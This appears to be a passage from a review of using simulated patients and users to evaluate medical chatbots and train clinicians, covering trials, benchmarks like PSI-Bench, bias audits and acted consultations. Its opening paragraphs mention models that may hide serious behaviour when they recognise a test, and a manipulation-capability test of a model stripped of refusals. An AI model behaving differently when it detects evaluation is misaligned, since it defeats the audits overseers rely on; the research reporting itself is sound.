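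The effects measured so far are mostly modest, and Anthropic describes those for Claude Sonnet 5 the same way. But an audit has to detect rare and serious behaviour, and these averages would barely change if a model hid such behaviour only when it recognised a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator has declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

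Using simulated people can also make a dangerous ability hard to measure. In September 2026, Anthropic tested whether a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without the usual refusals could run an online influence campaign. The score fell within the range the company associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated and nobody knew whether real people would have been as easy to persuade.

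## Medical tasks run with people and then with simulated people

A simulated customer who is too cooperative hides an agent's mistakes. In medicine, the same problem could lead a hospital to release a chatbot that tells someone with an emergency to rest at home. The Oxford trial by Bean and colleagues tested whether simulated patients would reveal such a failure by giving the same ten scenarios to members of the public, models working alone and simulated patients.

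### The trial with human participants

Each participant read a scenario, such as the student's sudden headache, and said what kind of care the patient needed and which medical conditions had influenced that choice. The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups and collected 600 responses from each. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's.

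A condition counted as relevant if it was among the diagnoses the doctors considered plausible. When the models received the full text of the scenarios, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

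The models' scores on medical exam questions would not have predicted this result. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on these questions, while people using it for the matching scenario scored below 20%.

### Where the information was lost

The researchers also measured how often the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition at any point in a conversation, which shows how much was lost before and after the mention.

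| A relevant condition appeared in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model's conversation with a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The person's final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |

The average fell by about 26 percentage points from the full scenario to the conversation, and by at least 34 more from the conversation to the final answer. StatsChat's *Medical chatbots* (2026), a post on a New Zealand statistics blog, asks whether the problem was the users' questions or the chatbots' answers. These figures suggest that it was both, and that users also had trouble recognising a good answer.

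To see what users left out, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of scenario and model. In 16 of them, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two others told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o correctly told one of them to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as an example of inconsistency. It may also show how much one missing detail can matter, since a sudden onset, which a doctor would have asked about, is a classic sign of the bleeding around the brain that this scenario describes.

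The chatbots also made mistakes. Two gave a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones when the user provided more detail, and another focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which were not central to the case.

Users were also poor at choosing among the suggestions. The chatbots named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than someone picking from the chatbot's list at random. Part of the drop in the table comes from the scoring, because users' shorter lists had less chance of including a correct condition.

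A chatbot that asks more questions might recover some of the missing information. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a Google study, had people in the United States try their own health questions on both an ordinary chatbot and one designed to ask for context first. Participants found the second chatbot more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but had no clear preference about which to use in future. The study measured satisfaction, so it does not show whether the extra questions led to better decisions.

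It is harder to find out why users ignored correct suggestions. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two experts rated the chatbots' communication in 12 of the trial's longest conversations, using a scale designed for doctors. When one chatbot failed to reply, one expert took it as a technical fault and the other took it as hostility.

### The same trial with simulated patients

Bean and colleagues then replaced the human participants with GPT-4o. They prompted it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use plain language, keep its messages fairly short and not invent symptoms. The simulated patient received a scenario and the same two questions, consulted one of the three chatbots and gave its answers. They ran each of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot ten times, for a total of 300 conversations.

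| Correct answers | Models alone | Simulated patients using a model | People using a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | below 34.5% |
| Course of action | 56.3% | 57.3% | below 44.2% |

The simulation reproduced a little over half of the drop from the models' own performance in identifying conditions, and showed no drop in choosing a course of action. A developer who had only these results would have concluded that people using the chatbot could choose the right care as often as the chatbot could alone.

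The simulated patients also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations, all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose the wrong one, so the ten runs were in effect one patient repeating nearly the same conversation. People almost never agree this closely. Even if 80% of people succeeded on a scenario, all ten people in a group would succeed only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

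This makes the simulated average less certain than its reported margin of error suggests. That margin, 5.6 points either way, is what 300 independent conversations would give. If the conversations provide only as much information as about 30 independent ones, the margin for predicting performance on other medical problems is closer to 18 points.

### What the regression slopes show

The more serious problem is that the simulated patients often succeeded and failed on different scenarios from people. To measure this, Bean and colleagues fitted a regression for each chatbot that predicts people's accuracy on a scenario from the simulated patients' accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that people do ten points better on scenarios where simulated patients do ten points better, while a slope of 0 would mean that the simulated patients' accuracy does not help predict people's.

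| Chatbot | Slope for course of action | Slope for conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The slopes matter more than the inflated average because a researcher can correct an average. If simulated patients did 14 points better than people on every scenario, subtracting 14 would give people's scores. No such correction works when the slope is zero. Suppose simulated patients always recognise the dangerous headache and never recognise gallstones, while people do equally badly on both. A developer relying on the simulated results would improve the chatbot's advice on gallstones and release the chatbot without fixing the headache problem.

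The slopes for the course of action are probably less discouraging than they look, though. A slope depends on how widely the two sets of scores are spread, as well as on how closely they are related:

slope = correlation × (spread of human scores / spread of simulated scores)

The slope can be low even when the simulation separates hard scenarios from easy ones perfectly. For example, if simulated patients score 0% on five hard scenarios and 100% on five easy ones, and people score 30% and 60%, the slope is only 0.3. Since nearly all the simulated scores in the trial were 0% or 100%, low slopes were almost inevitable. If the margins in the table are ordinary 95% intervals for ten scenarios, the slopes for the course of action correspond to correlations of roughly 0.7 for GPT-4o, 0.6 for Llama 3 and 0.4 for Command R+. Simulated patients may therefore have been moderately good at identifying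 the scenarios in which people choose the wrong care, though ten scenarios are too few to be sure. The results for conditions are still poor, because the correlations there are also zero or negative.

The regressions compare scenarios, so they do not show whether simulated patients could be used to identify the best of several chatbots. The trial could hardly have tested that, because people did about equally badly with all three chatbots.

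### Newer models and better simulators

All the models in the trial are now very old, and chatbots have improved a great deal since Bean and colleagues collected the human data between August and October 2024. The researchers expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether people using them would also do better.

In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) responded to a study in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. They argue that the exam-style format was to blame, because it forced the model to choose a letter and banned clarifying questions. They tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 17 scenarios, comparing that format with messages written as a patient might write them. Such messages test a chatbot more fairly, but the researcher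 still decides what information they include. The Oxford participants often left out something important, and only a test with people can show how well a 2026 chatbot would cope with that.

The simulated patients could also be much better. Bean and colleagues used the same model and one short persona prompt, adapted from earlier medical research, for every patient. More than ten runs per combination would have added little because the runs were so alike, but varied personas might have helped more. Matos (2026) analysed 2,053 real conversations between patients and a chatbot, then built a simulator that models a patient's symptoms, emotional state, conversational strategy and writing style separately. Fifteen people who tried to tell its conversations from real ones were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing.

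Realistic simulated conversations may still fail in different places from human ones. Researchers could check this by running the new simulator on the Oxford scenarios, with the same chatbots if they are still available. The scenarios and the 1,800 human conversations are public, so researchers would not have to collect the human data again.

The part of the trial with human participants has limits too. As in the τ-bench studies, the participants were acting, and a person with real gallstones knows where the pain is without reading a description. Real patients might therefore leave out less, or they might be too frightened or in too much pain to type. The trial cannot show which effect is larger. Mittal and colleagues based their simulated users on real conversations, but still found that the real conversations were longer and more varied than the simulated ones. They recommend monitoring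 chatbots after release.

### Discharge summaries

Hospitals could also use simulated patients to check whether people will understand the notes they take home. *Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four summaries from a database of anonymised hospital records. Two were short and two were long, with one simple and one difficult summary at each length.

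Ninety-nine people recruited online each read three of the summaries and answered ten questions about each one. Eight questions were about information, such as whether readers knew the names of all their medications, and two were about how clear and how difficult the summary was. Four models answered the same questions while playing people who varied in age, gender, ethnicity, education, and how often they saw a doctor or visited an emergency department.

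The table shows the average number of steps between the most common human answer and the most common simulated one. If most people choose "very clear" and the model usually chooses the next option down, the error is 1. Ma and colleagues calculated the human ceiling by repeatedly splitting the people in each group into random halves and comparing the halves.

| | Information, no degree | Information, degree | Clarity, no degree | Clarity, degree |
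|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 1.63 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 1.38 | 1.25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 1.38 | 1.13 |
| People (two halves) | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.65 |

Every model was further from people than people were from each other, and the models usually did worse on clarity than on information. Ma and colleagues also calculated the average distance between a random simulated answer and a random human one, but a model can do better on this measure just by varying its answers less. If people's answers are spread evenly over a scale from 1 to 5, two random people are 1.6 steps apart on average, while a model that always answers 3 is only 1.2 steps from them. Opus 4.6 looks better than a person on this measure when it plays people without a degree. Its answers about information were 0.76 steps from theirs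 on average, while theirs were 0.82 steps from one another.

The models tended to overestimate how easily people could find information. On three of the four summaries, Sonnet 4.5 almost always answered that it had identified basic facts, such as the medications or the diagnosis, while 54–87% of people gave an answer such as "not provided". This error depended heavily on the model. On questions about whether readers could identify such facts, Sonnet 4.5 matched the most common human answer 24% of the time and Opus 4.6 83% of the time.

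Sonnet 4.5 made the opposite mistake about how clear people without a degree would find the summaries. Its simulated readers rated them much less clear than real readers did, especially the short, difficult one. On three of the four summaries, the most common answer among real people without a degree was "very clear". A hospital relying on this model would simplify wording that readers were already satisfied with and overlook the facts they could not find. The readers most at risk may be those who find a note perfectly clear but cannot name the medicine it tells them to take.

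Some of the measured disagreement probably comes from the questionnaire. The largest gap was on a question about which symptoms should prompt a call to the doctor. Sonnet 4.5 always chose "all of the above", while the human answers were split almost equally between fever (34%), chest pain (33%) and shortness of breath (32%). But people could tick several boxes, and each tick counted separately, so the split would have looked the same if everyone had ticked all three symptoms. The model could not tick all three because it had to answer with a single letter.

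Asking the models to reason before answering did not fix the missing variation. Ma and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to explain how the person would interpret the summary before choosing an answer. This brought Sonnet 4.5's answers about information in the short, difficult summary much closer to people's. But when people rated the clarity of the long, difficult summary, 23% of their answers were in the middle of the scale or one step below, and neither model ever chose those options, so the simulation left out the readers a hospital most needs to hear from.

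In the published study, gender differences are mostly small and go in different directions for different models. They do not support the large gap reported in an earlier abstract of the same research, *Simulating the Patient's Perspective* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), in which simulated men were 97% accurate and simulated women 44%.

The human sample was small and young for this purpose. Only one of the 99 people was 65 or older, although a third of the personas were 65. None of the people were recruited as patients leaving hospital. The study also used only one summary of each type, so the apparent effect of length or difficulty could be due to something else in the text.

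### Medical students interviewing a simulated patient

Medical schools use standardised patients to teach students to interview people, and a simulated patient would be available at any hour. Yanagita (2026) compared the two in a randomised crossover trial, published in November, with 48 fifth-year students at Chiba University Hospital in Japan. Each student interviewed a text-based patient played by GPT-4o and a doctor acting as a patient, in random order and at least three days apart, covering the same two cases, depression and appendicitis, with both. Two specialists rated the interviews.

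Students scored an average of 23.9 with the human patient and 22.7 with the simulated one. The 1.24-point difference is about 0.7 of a standard deviation. Students did better with the human patient on history taking and overall competence. They were about equally satisfied with both patients and reported similar rapport, but felt more actively engaged in history taking with the simulated one (6.2 against 5.8 on a seven-point scale).

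The trial changed two things at once, because the simulated patient typed and the human one spoke in person. A third kind of interview, with a human patient who types, would allow researchers to split the difference into two parts:

total difference = (human in person − human typing) + (human typing − simulated typing)

The first part is the effect of text, and the second is the effect of simulation. Typing could lower scores even if the simulated patient were perfect, because it is slower than speaking and hides facial expressions and tone of voice. The specialists would also have known which kind of interview they were rating, because one was recorded as a chat log and the other as a video.

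In *Simulated patient systems powered by large language model-based AI agents*, twenty medical students interviewed both trained volunteers and a simulated patient called AIPatient through the same text interface, which hid who was replying. The students rated AIPatient about as highly as the volunteers or higher on most qualities, including how well it kept to the script (4.32 against 4.08). This suggests that much of the gap in Chiba came from typing. But the study was small, and it measured students' opinions of the patients, while the Chiba trial measured how well students performed.

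*Utility of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Japanese Medical Interview Training*, a pilot study with qualified doctors, likewise cannot separate the effect of typing from the effect of simulating the patient. The doctors scored lower with a typed GPT patient on several skills, including communication, history taking and physical examination. Physical examination is hard to demonstrate by typing, whether a person or a model replies. The study also suggests that typing made it difficult to express empathy.

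A school that wanted to grade students with simulated patients would also need to know whether the same students do well with human and simulated patients. The published figures from Chiba imply a correlation of only about 0.1 between students' scores with the two. The reported test result implies that the differences between each student's two scores had a standard deviation of about 2.3, close to the roughly 2.4 (1.7 × √2) expected if the scores were unrelated. Simulation may not be the cause of the weak correlation, because students in the same year have similar abilities and anyone's performance varies from one interview to the next. Each student interviewed the human patient about two cases, so comparing those two scores would show how consistent the students were without simulation.

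## Simulated patients' language compared with human patients' language

Students who practise on a simulated patient learn from its replies how patients talk. If it answers every question fully and clearly, they get little practice with people who ramble, hesitate or hold something back. Researchers check for this by comparing transcripts of simulated patients with transcripts of people. The people in those transcripts were acting or paid to chat, so matching them does not show that a simulated patient talks like a real one.

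### How researchers build a simulated patient

A simulated patient usually combines a case record that supplies the facts, a persona that governs how the patient talks, and rules about when to disclose each fact. PatientSim (Kyung et al., 2025) simulates emergency department patients. *Think Like a Doctor* (Won, Kook and Jo, 2026) used it with profiles drawn from anonymised hospital records. Each profile gives the patient's age, gender and main complaint, the symptoms they confirmed or denied at the hospital, and their medical, family and social history. The persona sets the patient's language proficiency, personality, recall and level of confusion. A patient with poor proficiency answers in short fragments, a distrustful one hesitates to share information, and a very confused one wanders off the subject. Three annotators checked 265 replies against the profiles and found contradictions in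 only 0.75% of them.

In Patient-Ψ, a 2024 system for training therapists, a language model plays the patient. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes the central part of Patient-Ψ as a cognitive model, a structured account of how a patient's thoughts, beliefs, emotions and behaviour connect. The idea comes from cognitive behavioural therapy. For example, a man who believes he is a burden might take an unanswered message as a rejection, feel hopeless and stop calling his friends. The language model plays him from this account, so it has a basis for answering a trainee's questions when the case record does not cover them.

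The simplest way to control what a simulated patient discloses is a sentence in the prompt. *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues, 2025) told GPT-4o to start with the main complaint and mention other symptoms only when asked or when relevant. PsyCPG, a method from *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026), gives each fact its own disclosure level: the patient may volunteer it, mention it when the topic comes up, reveal it only in answer to a direct question, or hold it back at first because it is sensitive.

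Two psychology experts interviewed patients built with PsyCPG and patients that the same model played from the raw case record, with 30 interviews of each kind. They flagged excessive disclosure in three of the PsyCPG interviews and 11 of the others, and artificial expression in two of the PsyCPG interviews and 12 of the others. PsyCPG patients had a life story and a personality as well as disclosure levels, so the disclosure levels may not explain the whole difference.

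In long conversations, the model may also contradict what it said earlier. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) first put the whole case in the prompt, but the simulated patient invented and revised its medical history during the interview. They then gave each patient a bank of about 200 memories and retrieved the five closest matches to each question. The patients still made occasional mistakes, such as one that mentioned drinking wine although its profile listed no alcohol.

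### Measures of a patient's language

Length is the easiest thing to compare. Hoang and colleagues turn the average number of words into a score that is equivalent to:

similarity = 100 × smaller average / larger average

A simulated patient that writes 64 words per message, compared with 18 for people, scores 28.

Researchers often use a measure called MTLD to assess how varied a person's vocabulary is. A program reads the text and tracks the number of different words as a share of all the words so far. When the share falls to 0.72, the program records how many words that took and starts again from the next word. In "I was tired and I was sad", this happens at the sixth word. The score is the average length of these runs, so people who repeat words often score low.

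Programs can also count fillers such as "um" and "oh". Researchers track how emotion changes over a conversation by having a model label each message as positive, negative or neutral, then comparing the share of each label at each turn.

The order in which patients disclose facts is harder to compare. Many studies put the doctor's questions from a recorded interview to the model one at a time, which gives each simulated reply a human counterpart but also fixes much of the order. In one interview, the doctor refers to a wheeze as if the patient had already mentioned it. The simulated patient had not, but replied that it noticed the wheeze mostly at night. A free conversation avoids this problem, but then the person and the model answer different questions. Experts' flags for excessive disclosure are therefore better evidence of order than a comparison of replayed interviews.

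### PSI-Bench

Hoang and colleagues derived a patient profile from each of 1,398 human conversations related to depression. Seven language models then played these patients in free conversations of up to 16 patient turns, with another model as the therapist. Each patient model was run under two frameworks, Patient-Ψ and Roleplay-doh. Roleplay-doh turns experts' feedback into written principles and checks every reply against them. The ranges below cover all 14 combinations of model and framework.

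| Measure | People | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 18 | 64–319 |
| Words per sentence | 9 | 15–28 |
| Average vocabulary score | 66 | 58–118 |
| Standard deviation of vocabulary scores | 23.8 | 6.9–9.8 |
| Messages with a marker of depression | 34% | 50–93% |
| Markers per 1,000 tokens (roughly words) | 23.6 | 5.6–22.3 |

The markers are words such as "always" and "never", words for low mood, and hesitations. Message length explains most of the apparent conflict between the last two rows. An 18-word message at the human rate contains about 0.4 markers, while a simulated patient's 142-word message, at 17 markers per 1,000 words, contains about 2.4. Trainees would therefore see a sign of depression in almost every simulated message, surrounded by far more text than a person would write.

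Simulated and human patients differed even more in how their emotions changed during the conversation. Hoang and colleagues labelled each message by whether the patient was stuck in the problem, starting to reflect on it or showing real change. Throughout the 16 turns, more than 40% of human patients were still stuck in the problem. Simulated patients started to move on by about the third turn, and their messages quickly went from negative to positive. Between 30% and 50% of human patients were emotionally neutral at any turn, while simulated patients almost never were after the first turn. A trainee who had practised only on simulated patients might expect insight within minutes and see a real patient's slow progress as a failure.

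Part of this speed could come from the therapist, because the human patients talked to human therapists while the simulated patients talked to a model. The result was the same with a second therapist model, trained on psychotherapists' preferences, but no human therapist interviewed the simulated patients. Such interviews would show how much of the difference comes from the patient.

Simulated patients also varied less from one another. Their vocabulary scores had less than half the spread of people's, though the measure probably exaggerates the difference, because scores from short texts are less stable and simulated patients wrote far more. If the score behaves like an average over separate stretches of text, writing eight times as much would by itself cut the random part of the spread to about a third. The emotional labels do not have this problem, and they also show simulated patients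 following much the same path, while people followed several.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored highest for overall similarity to people, with 61.8 out of 100 in Patient-Ψ, although it still wrote about 142 words per message. The lowest score was 33.3, from gpt-oss-120b in Roleplay-doh. Hoang and colleagues conclude that the framework matters more than the model. This holds for model size, since larger models in the same family were not reliably better. But Patient-Ψ scored only eight points higher than Roleplay-doh on average, while the best and worst models within Patient-Ψ were 15 points apart, so a school should test both the framework and the model.

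### Agreement with mental health professionals

Twenty mental health professionals checked the ranking by comparing pairs of simulated conversations and choosing the one in each pair that sounded more like a real patient. The majority choice in groups of five matched the benchmark's ranking 91.7% of the time (kappa 0.82). Individual professionals agreed with one another much less (kappa 0.43).

The 0.82 comes from a fairly easy version of the task, because the two simulators in each pair were at least four places apart in the ranking and the professionals could see a human conversation for the same profile. The professionals also saw only the first three patient messages, so their choices don't show whether emotions that change more slowly over 16 turns seem more realistic. The result supports using PSI-Bench to separate good simulators from bad ones, but not to choose between simulators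 that rank close together.

The professionals' comments fit the measurements. They described the less realistic patients as too polished, too self-aware and too quick to suggest solutions. The more realistic ones wrote shorter, less certain messages and corrected themselves.

Earlier evaluations mostly asked a model judge to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a simulated patient's replies fitted its profile. Hoang and colleagues point out that in the original Patient-Ψ study, these ratings showed the opposite trend to experts' ratings. This may be because a judge comparing replies with a profile gives higher ratings to a patient who states the profile's contents clearly and completely, which the professionals here found unrealistic.

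### Two studies of the same interviews

Two papers from the University of Texas at Dallas seem to disagree about how much language models sound like people when they play patients. Both papers used recorded interviews about respiratory illness in which senior medical students questioned resident doctors who played the patients, and both put the same questions to language models.

In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, 50 psychology undergraduates read ten human dialogues and ten in which GPT-4o simulated the patient, and decided which were which. Half the students received a hint that computers write more formally, avoid "um" and repeat fewer words.

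| | Human dialogues judged human | Simulated dialogues judged human | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 77.8% | 67.8% | 55.0% |
| Hint | 84.6% | 48.3% | 68.3% |

Students could barely tell simulated dialogues from human ones until they knew what to look for. The gap between the first two columns was ten points without the hint and 36 points with it. Across both groups, students correctly identified 42% of simulated dialogues, which is below the 50% expected by chance. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues treat this figure as a pass on the Turing test. The gap is a better measure because students called most dialogues human, and a student who called every dialogue human would have identified none of the simulated ones.

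Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, analysed ten models' replies to 1,095 questions. People averaged 1.12 interjections per reply, including fillers and hesitations, and the models averaged 0.48 to 0.96. Every model had a more varied vocabulary than people and kept closer to the wording or subject of the doctor's question. The models' replies were neutral less often than people's, by 18 percentage points, and more often expressed fear, disgust or sadness.

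Both results can be true, because a difference can be clear across a thousand replies and almost useless for judging one. Suppose fillers appear in 40% of human replies and 30% of simulated ones. A reader who labels replies with fillers as human and the rest as simulated will be right 55% of the time. With 1,000 replies of each kind, the ten-point gap is nearly five times its standard error, so a researcher could be confident that it was real. Students in the reading test saw longer dialogues, which contain more clues, but without the hint they did not seem to know which clues mattered.

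The choice of model also affects reply length. GPT-4o averaged 11.8 words per reply, close to the human 12.9, so length did little to distinguish it from a human patient. Most of the other models wrote much more. Mixtral 8x7B averaged 89.7 words, which probably made it easy for readers to identify. GPT-4o's short replies also show that simulated patients are not always as wordy as those in PSI-Bench. Questions such as "Have you had any fevers?" call for shorter answers than therapists' questions often do.

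Some of the measured differences may come from the method. The human patients spoke while the models wrote, and people also leave out most of their "ums" when they type. A general-purpose classifier assigned the emotion labels and marked 13.5% of the human replies as disgust, possibly because of descriptions of green sputum in interviews about coughs. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues did not check these measurements against the impressions of clinicians or students, so it is unclear which differences a trainee would notice.

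### Making patients vaguer

Won and colleagues tried to correct one unrealistic feature of simulated patients, which is how precisely they describe their symptoms. They instructed PatientSim to say "my belly" instead of naming a spot, to call a pain "weird" or "bad" instead of "stabbing", to avoid exact times, and to play a patient who doesn't know what made the symptom better or worse. Three physicians then compared the original and vaguer versions in 41 dialogues, where the two versions differed only in the patient's last reply.

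Of the 41 dialogues, the physicians preferred the vaguer patient in 19 (46.3%) and the original in 10 (24.4%), and rated the two as comparable in 12 (29.3%). If the two versions were equally realistic, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 10 would still occur about 14% of the time. The physicians also hardly agreed with one another. Gwet's coefficient was 0.06 overall and 0.48 on the 19 dialogues where a specialist in digestive diseases expressed a preference. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that the vaguer patient is more realistic.

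The physicians' comments are more useful than the totals. They said that real patients are often vague but rarely indifferent, and usually have some idea of where it hurts. Two physicians who read ten complete dialogues found the vagueness plausible but objected to symptoms that appeared abruptly near the end and to patients who diagnosed themselves. The self-diagnosis came from an instruction in the prompt that was meant to make patients less precise but made some of them sound oddly knowledgeable. It told fluent patients to name a disease they suspected instead of describing the symptom, for example by saying that their chest pain was probably angina.

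Vague descriptions also affect the results when a diagnostic system is tested on simulated patients. Won and colleagues used these patients to test their own system and attributed 40 of its 162 misdiagnoses to subjective or vague descriptions. In one case, a patient with appendicitis said the pain was in the upper stomach, and the system suggested gallbladder disease. Because the researchers set the level of vagueness, the number of such errors does not measure how often real patients would cause them.

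### The interviewer's language

A patient's replies also depend on how the interviewer talks. Shi and colleagues compared six interviews by psychiatrists and psychologists with ten by GPT-4o, using the same two simulated psychiatric patients. The clinicians' messages averaged 15.6 words, while GPT-4o's averaged 22.2. GPT-4o began 77% of its questions in yes-or-no form, compared with 34% for the clinicians, though it often added an alternative that let the patient say more.

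About 9% of the clinicians' messages contained no question, while every message from GPT-4o contained one. In one interview, a clinician remarked that the patient could not fight their way out of the numbness, and the patient disclosed more in reply than they had to the question before it. This single example suggests that a test in which the interviewer only asks questions can miss part of what a patient would reveal, but the patient was a language model, and people might respond differently.

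GPT-4o drew out 88.0% of the background facts that applied to the patient, such as family history and substance use, while the clinicians drew out 38.9%. It also identified a safety concern in nine of ten interviews, compared with three of six for the clinicians. But in six of its interviews, GPT-4o changed the subject without acknowledging a worrying disclosure from the patient. When one patient deflected a question about self-harm, a clinician stayed on the subject for six consecutive messages and asked again directly. After a similar answer, GPT-4o asked about concentration.

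These results matter for PSI-Bench, where a model played the therapist in every simulated conversation. A therapist that moves on after each answer could make a patient seem to progress faster than a therapist who stays with the problem would. Transcripts from human interviewers would be a better test of how simulated patients talk, but Shi and colleagues had only six.

### Demographic stereotypes

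A simulated patient can sound natural in every reply and still give students a false idea of who gets ill or takes risks. *AI Patient Simulators Train Doctors on Biased Stereotypes* (Yesil, 2026) describes a medRxiv preprint in which researchers audited simulated patients in a consultation about PrEP, medicine that prevents HIV infection. They varied six demographic factors in 216 combinations and ran 4,320 conversations with fixed questions. The cases included anal sex for 100% of gay men, 83% of bisexual men and 3% of heterosexual men. Together, the six factors explained 32% of the variation in sexual risk.

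Some difference between these groups is realistic, but a rule with almost no exceptions is not. Students who met only these patients could learn to infer risk from a man's sexual orientation instead of asking about his behavior. They might then fail to offer PrEP to a heterosexual man who needed it.

The audit also examined the case scripts and the live role-play separately. The model wrote women as heavier drinkers in the scripts but played them as lighter drinkers in conversation, and the two biases cancelled out. A school that checked only the finished conversations would miss both. If it then replaced the scripts with better ones written by doctors, the role-play bias would no longer be offset and would show up in the conversations.

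Newer models that reason before answering can still reproduce such stereotypes. Scimex's *New AI models still reproduce racial and gender stereotypes in medicine* reports on a study in which researchers read the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The model chose patients' demographics by associating groups with diseases, without referring to figures on how common those diseases were in each group.

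*Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026), an audit of simulated mental-health patients, raises the possibility that racial bias appears more in the words and stories a model gives patients than in the relationships between their questionnaire answers, but it does not settle the question. If so, checking questionnaire scores alone would miss the bias, and someone would have to read the transcripts.

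### The people in the reference conversations

Privacy rules make recordings of real patients in ordinary care hard to obtain, so none of these comparisons use them. Their human conversations come from the following collections instead.

| Collection | Conversations used | Source of the patients' words |
|---|---|---|
| ESC, in PSI-Bench | 923 | Crowd-workers seeking support in a chat |
| HOPE, in PSI-Bench | 308 | Counselling transcripts, not authentic therapy recordings |
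| AnnoMI, in PSI-Bench | 167 | Motivational interviews, not authentic therapy recordings |
| Respiratory interviews, in the two Dallas papers | 44 and 21 | Resident doctors acting as patients |

About two-thirds of the PSI-Bench conversations are crowd-workers' chats, so the human average of 18 words per message may partly reflect how people type in a chat window. Patients speaking in a therapy room could say much more at a time. The resident doctors in the respiratory interviews, by contrast, had an advantage over ordinary patients because they knew which symptoms a doctor would want to hear about.

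The hospital records behind the PatientSim profiles describe real patients, but they contain what clinicians wrote down, so the model still has to invent how the patient said it. A simulated patient that matched the Dallas interviews perfectly would talk like a doctor playing a patient with a cough. Whether that is close enough to how real patients talk depends on how acted consultations differ from real ones.

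## Acted consultations compared with real clinical practice

Medical schools and licensing bodies use standardised patients so that every candidate faces the same case. Linguists have compared recordings of these exams with recordings of real consultations to see what the acting changes. They mainly use conversation analysis, which relies on transcripts that mark pauses, overlaps and changes of pitch to work out what speakers are doing in each turn. Asking the participants is less reliable. Actors and candidates tend to call their role-plays realistic, and doctors have failed to spot standardised patients who turned up unannounced. Atkins, Roberts and colleagues (2016), in *Simulated consultations*, argue that both tests can miss important differences in the talk.

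### Exam role-plays and GP consultations

*Assessing health professionals' communication through role-play* (Atkins, 2019) compared 50 role-plays from a British exam for general practitioners with 37 real consultations at London practices. The role-plays averaged about 2,000 words and the real consultations about 3,000. Doctors did 68% of the talking in the exam and 61% in practice. If those shares apply to the word counts, real patients said nearly twice as much as actors on average (about 1,160 words against 630).

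Acted consultations differ from real ones from the patient's first answer. Across all the exam cases, actors' answers to the doctor's opening question lasted 11 seconds on average, compared with 27 seconds in Heritage and Robinson's earlier study of real consultations. In one case, a woman says that her sister's baby has cystic fibrosis and asks whether her own children will get it. The script ends there, so the actor stops and the candidate has to ask for more. In 28 of the 50 role-plays, the candidate did so with some version of "tell me more about", a phrase that the real GPs rarely used. The actors seldom added much in reply. One gave a few halting lines about the baby's infections, and the candidate moved on to yes-or-no questions.

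In one of the real consultations, the doctor said "morning", turned from the computer to the patient and said nothing else for nearly two minutes. The patient described tiredness, dizziness and bullying at work. She began to cry and kept talking after the doctor silently passed her a box of tissues. Atkins points out that this approach would be hard to use in the exam, because the actor would not keep talking.

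Staying silent is also risky when an examiner is listening for empathy. Two candidates who passed the cystic fibrosis case acknowledged the bad news before asking for more information. One who failed said "sure, sure" and asked when the patient had found out, and the feedback was that he had not shown sensitivity to her feelings. Examiners complained that stock phrases sounded rehearsed, yet the candidates who passed used slightly more of them. Success seemed to depend on saying them at the expected moment.

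The candidate who failed also faced a slightly different performance. The actor delivered both scripted lines in one go with the other two candidates, but with him she dropped her pitch after the first line, closed her mouth and nodded four times, as if waiting for a reply that did not come. A simulated patient that types the same opening every time would avoid this unfairness, but it would also remove the cues that a doctor has to learn to read.

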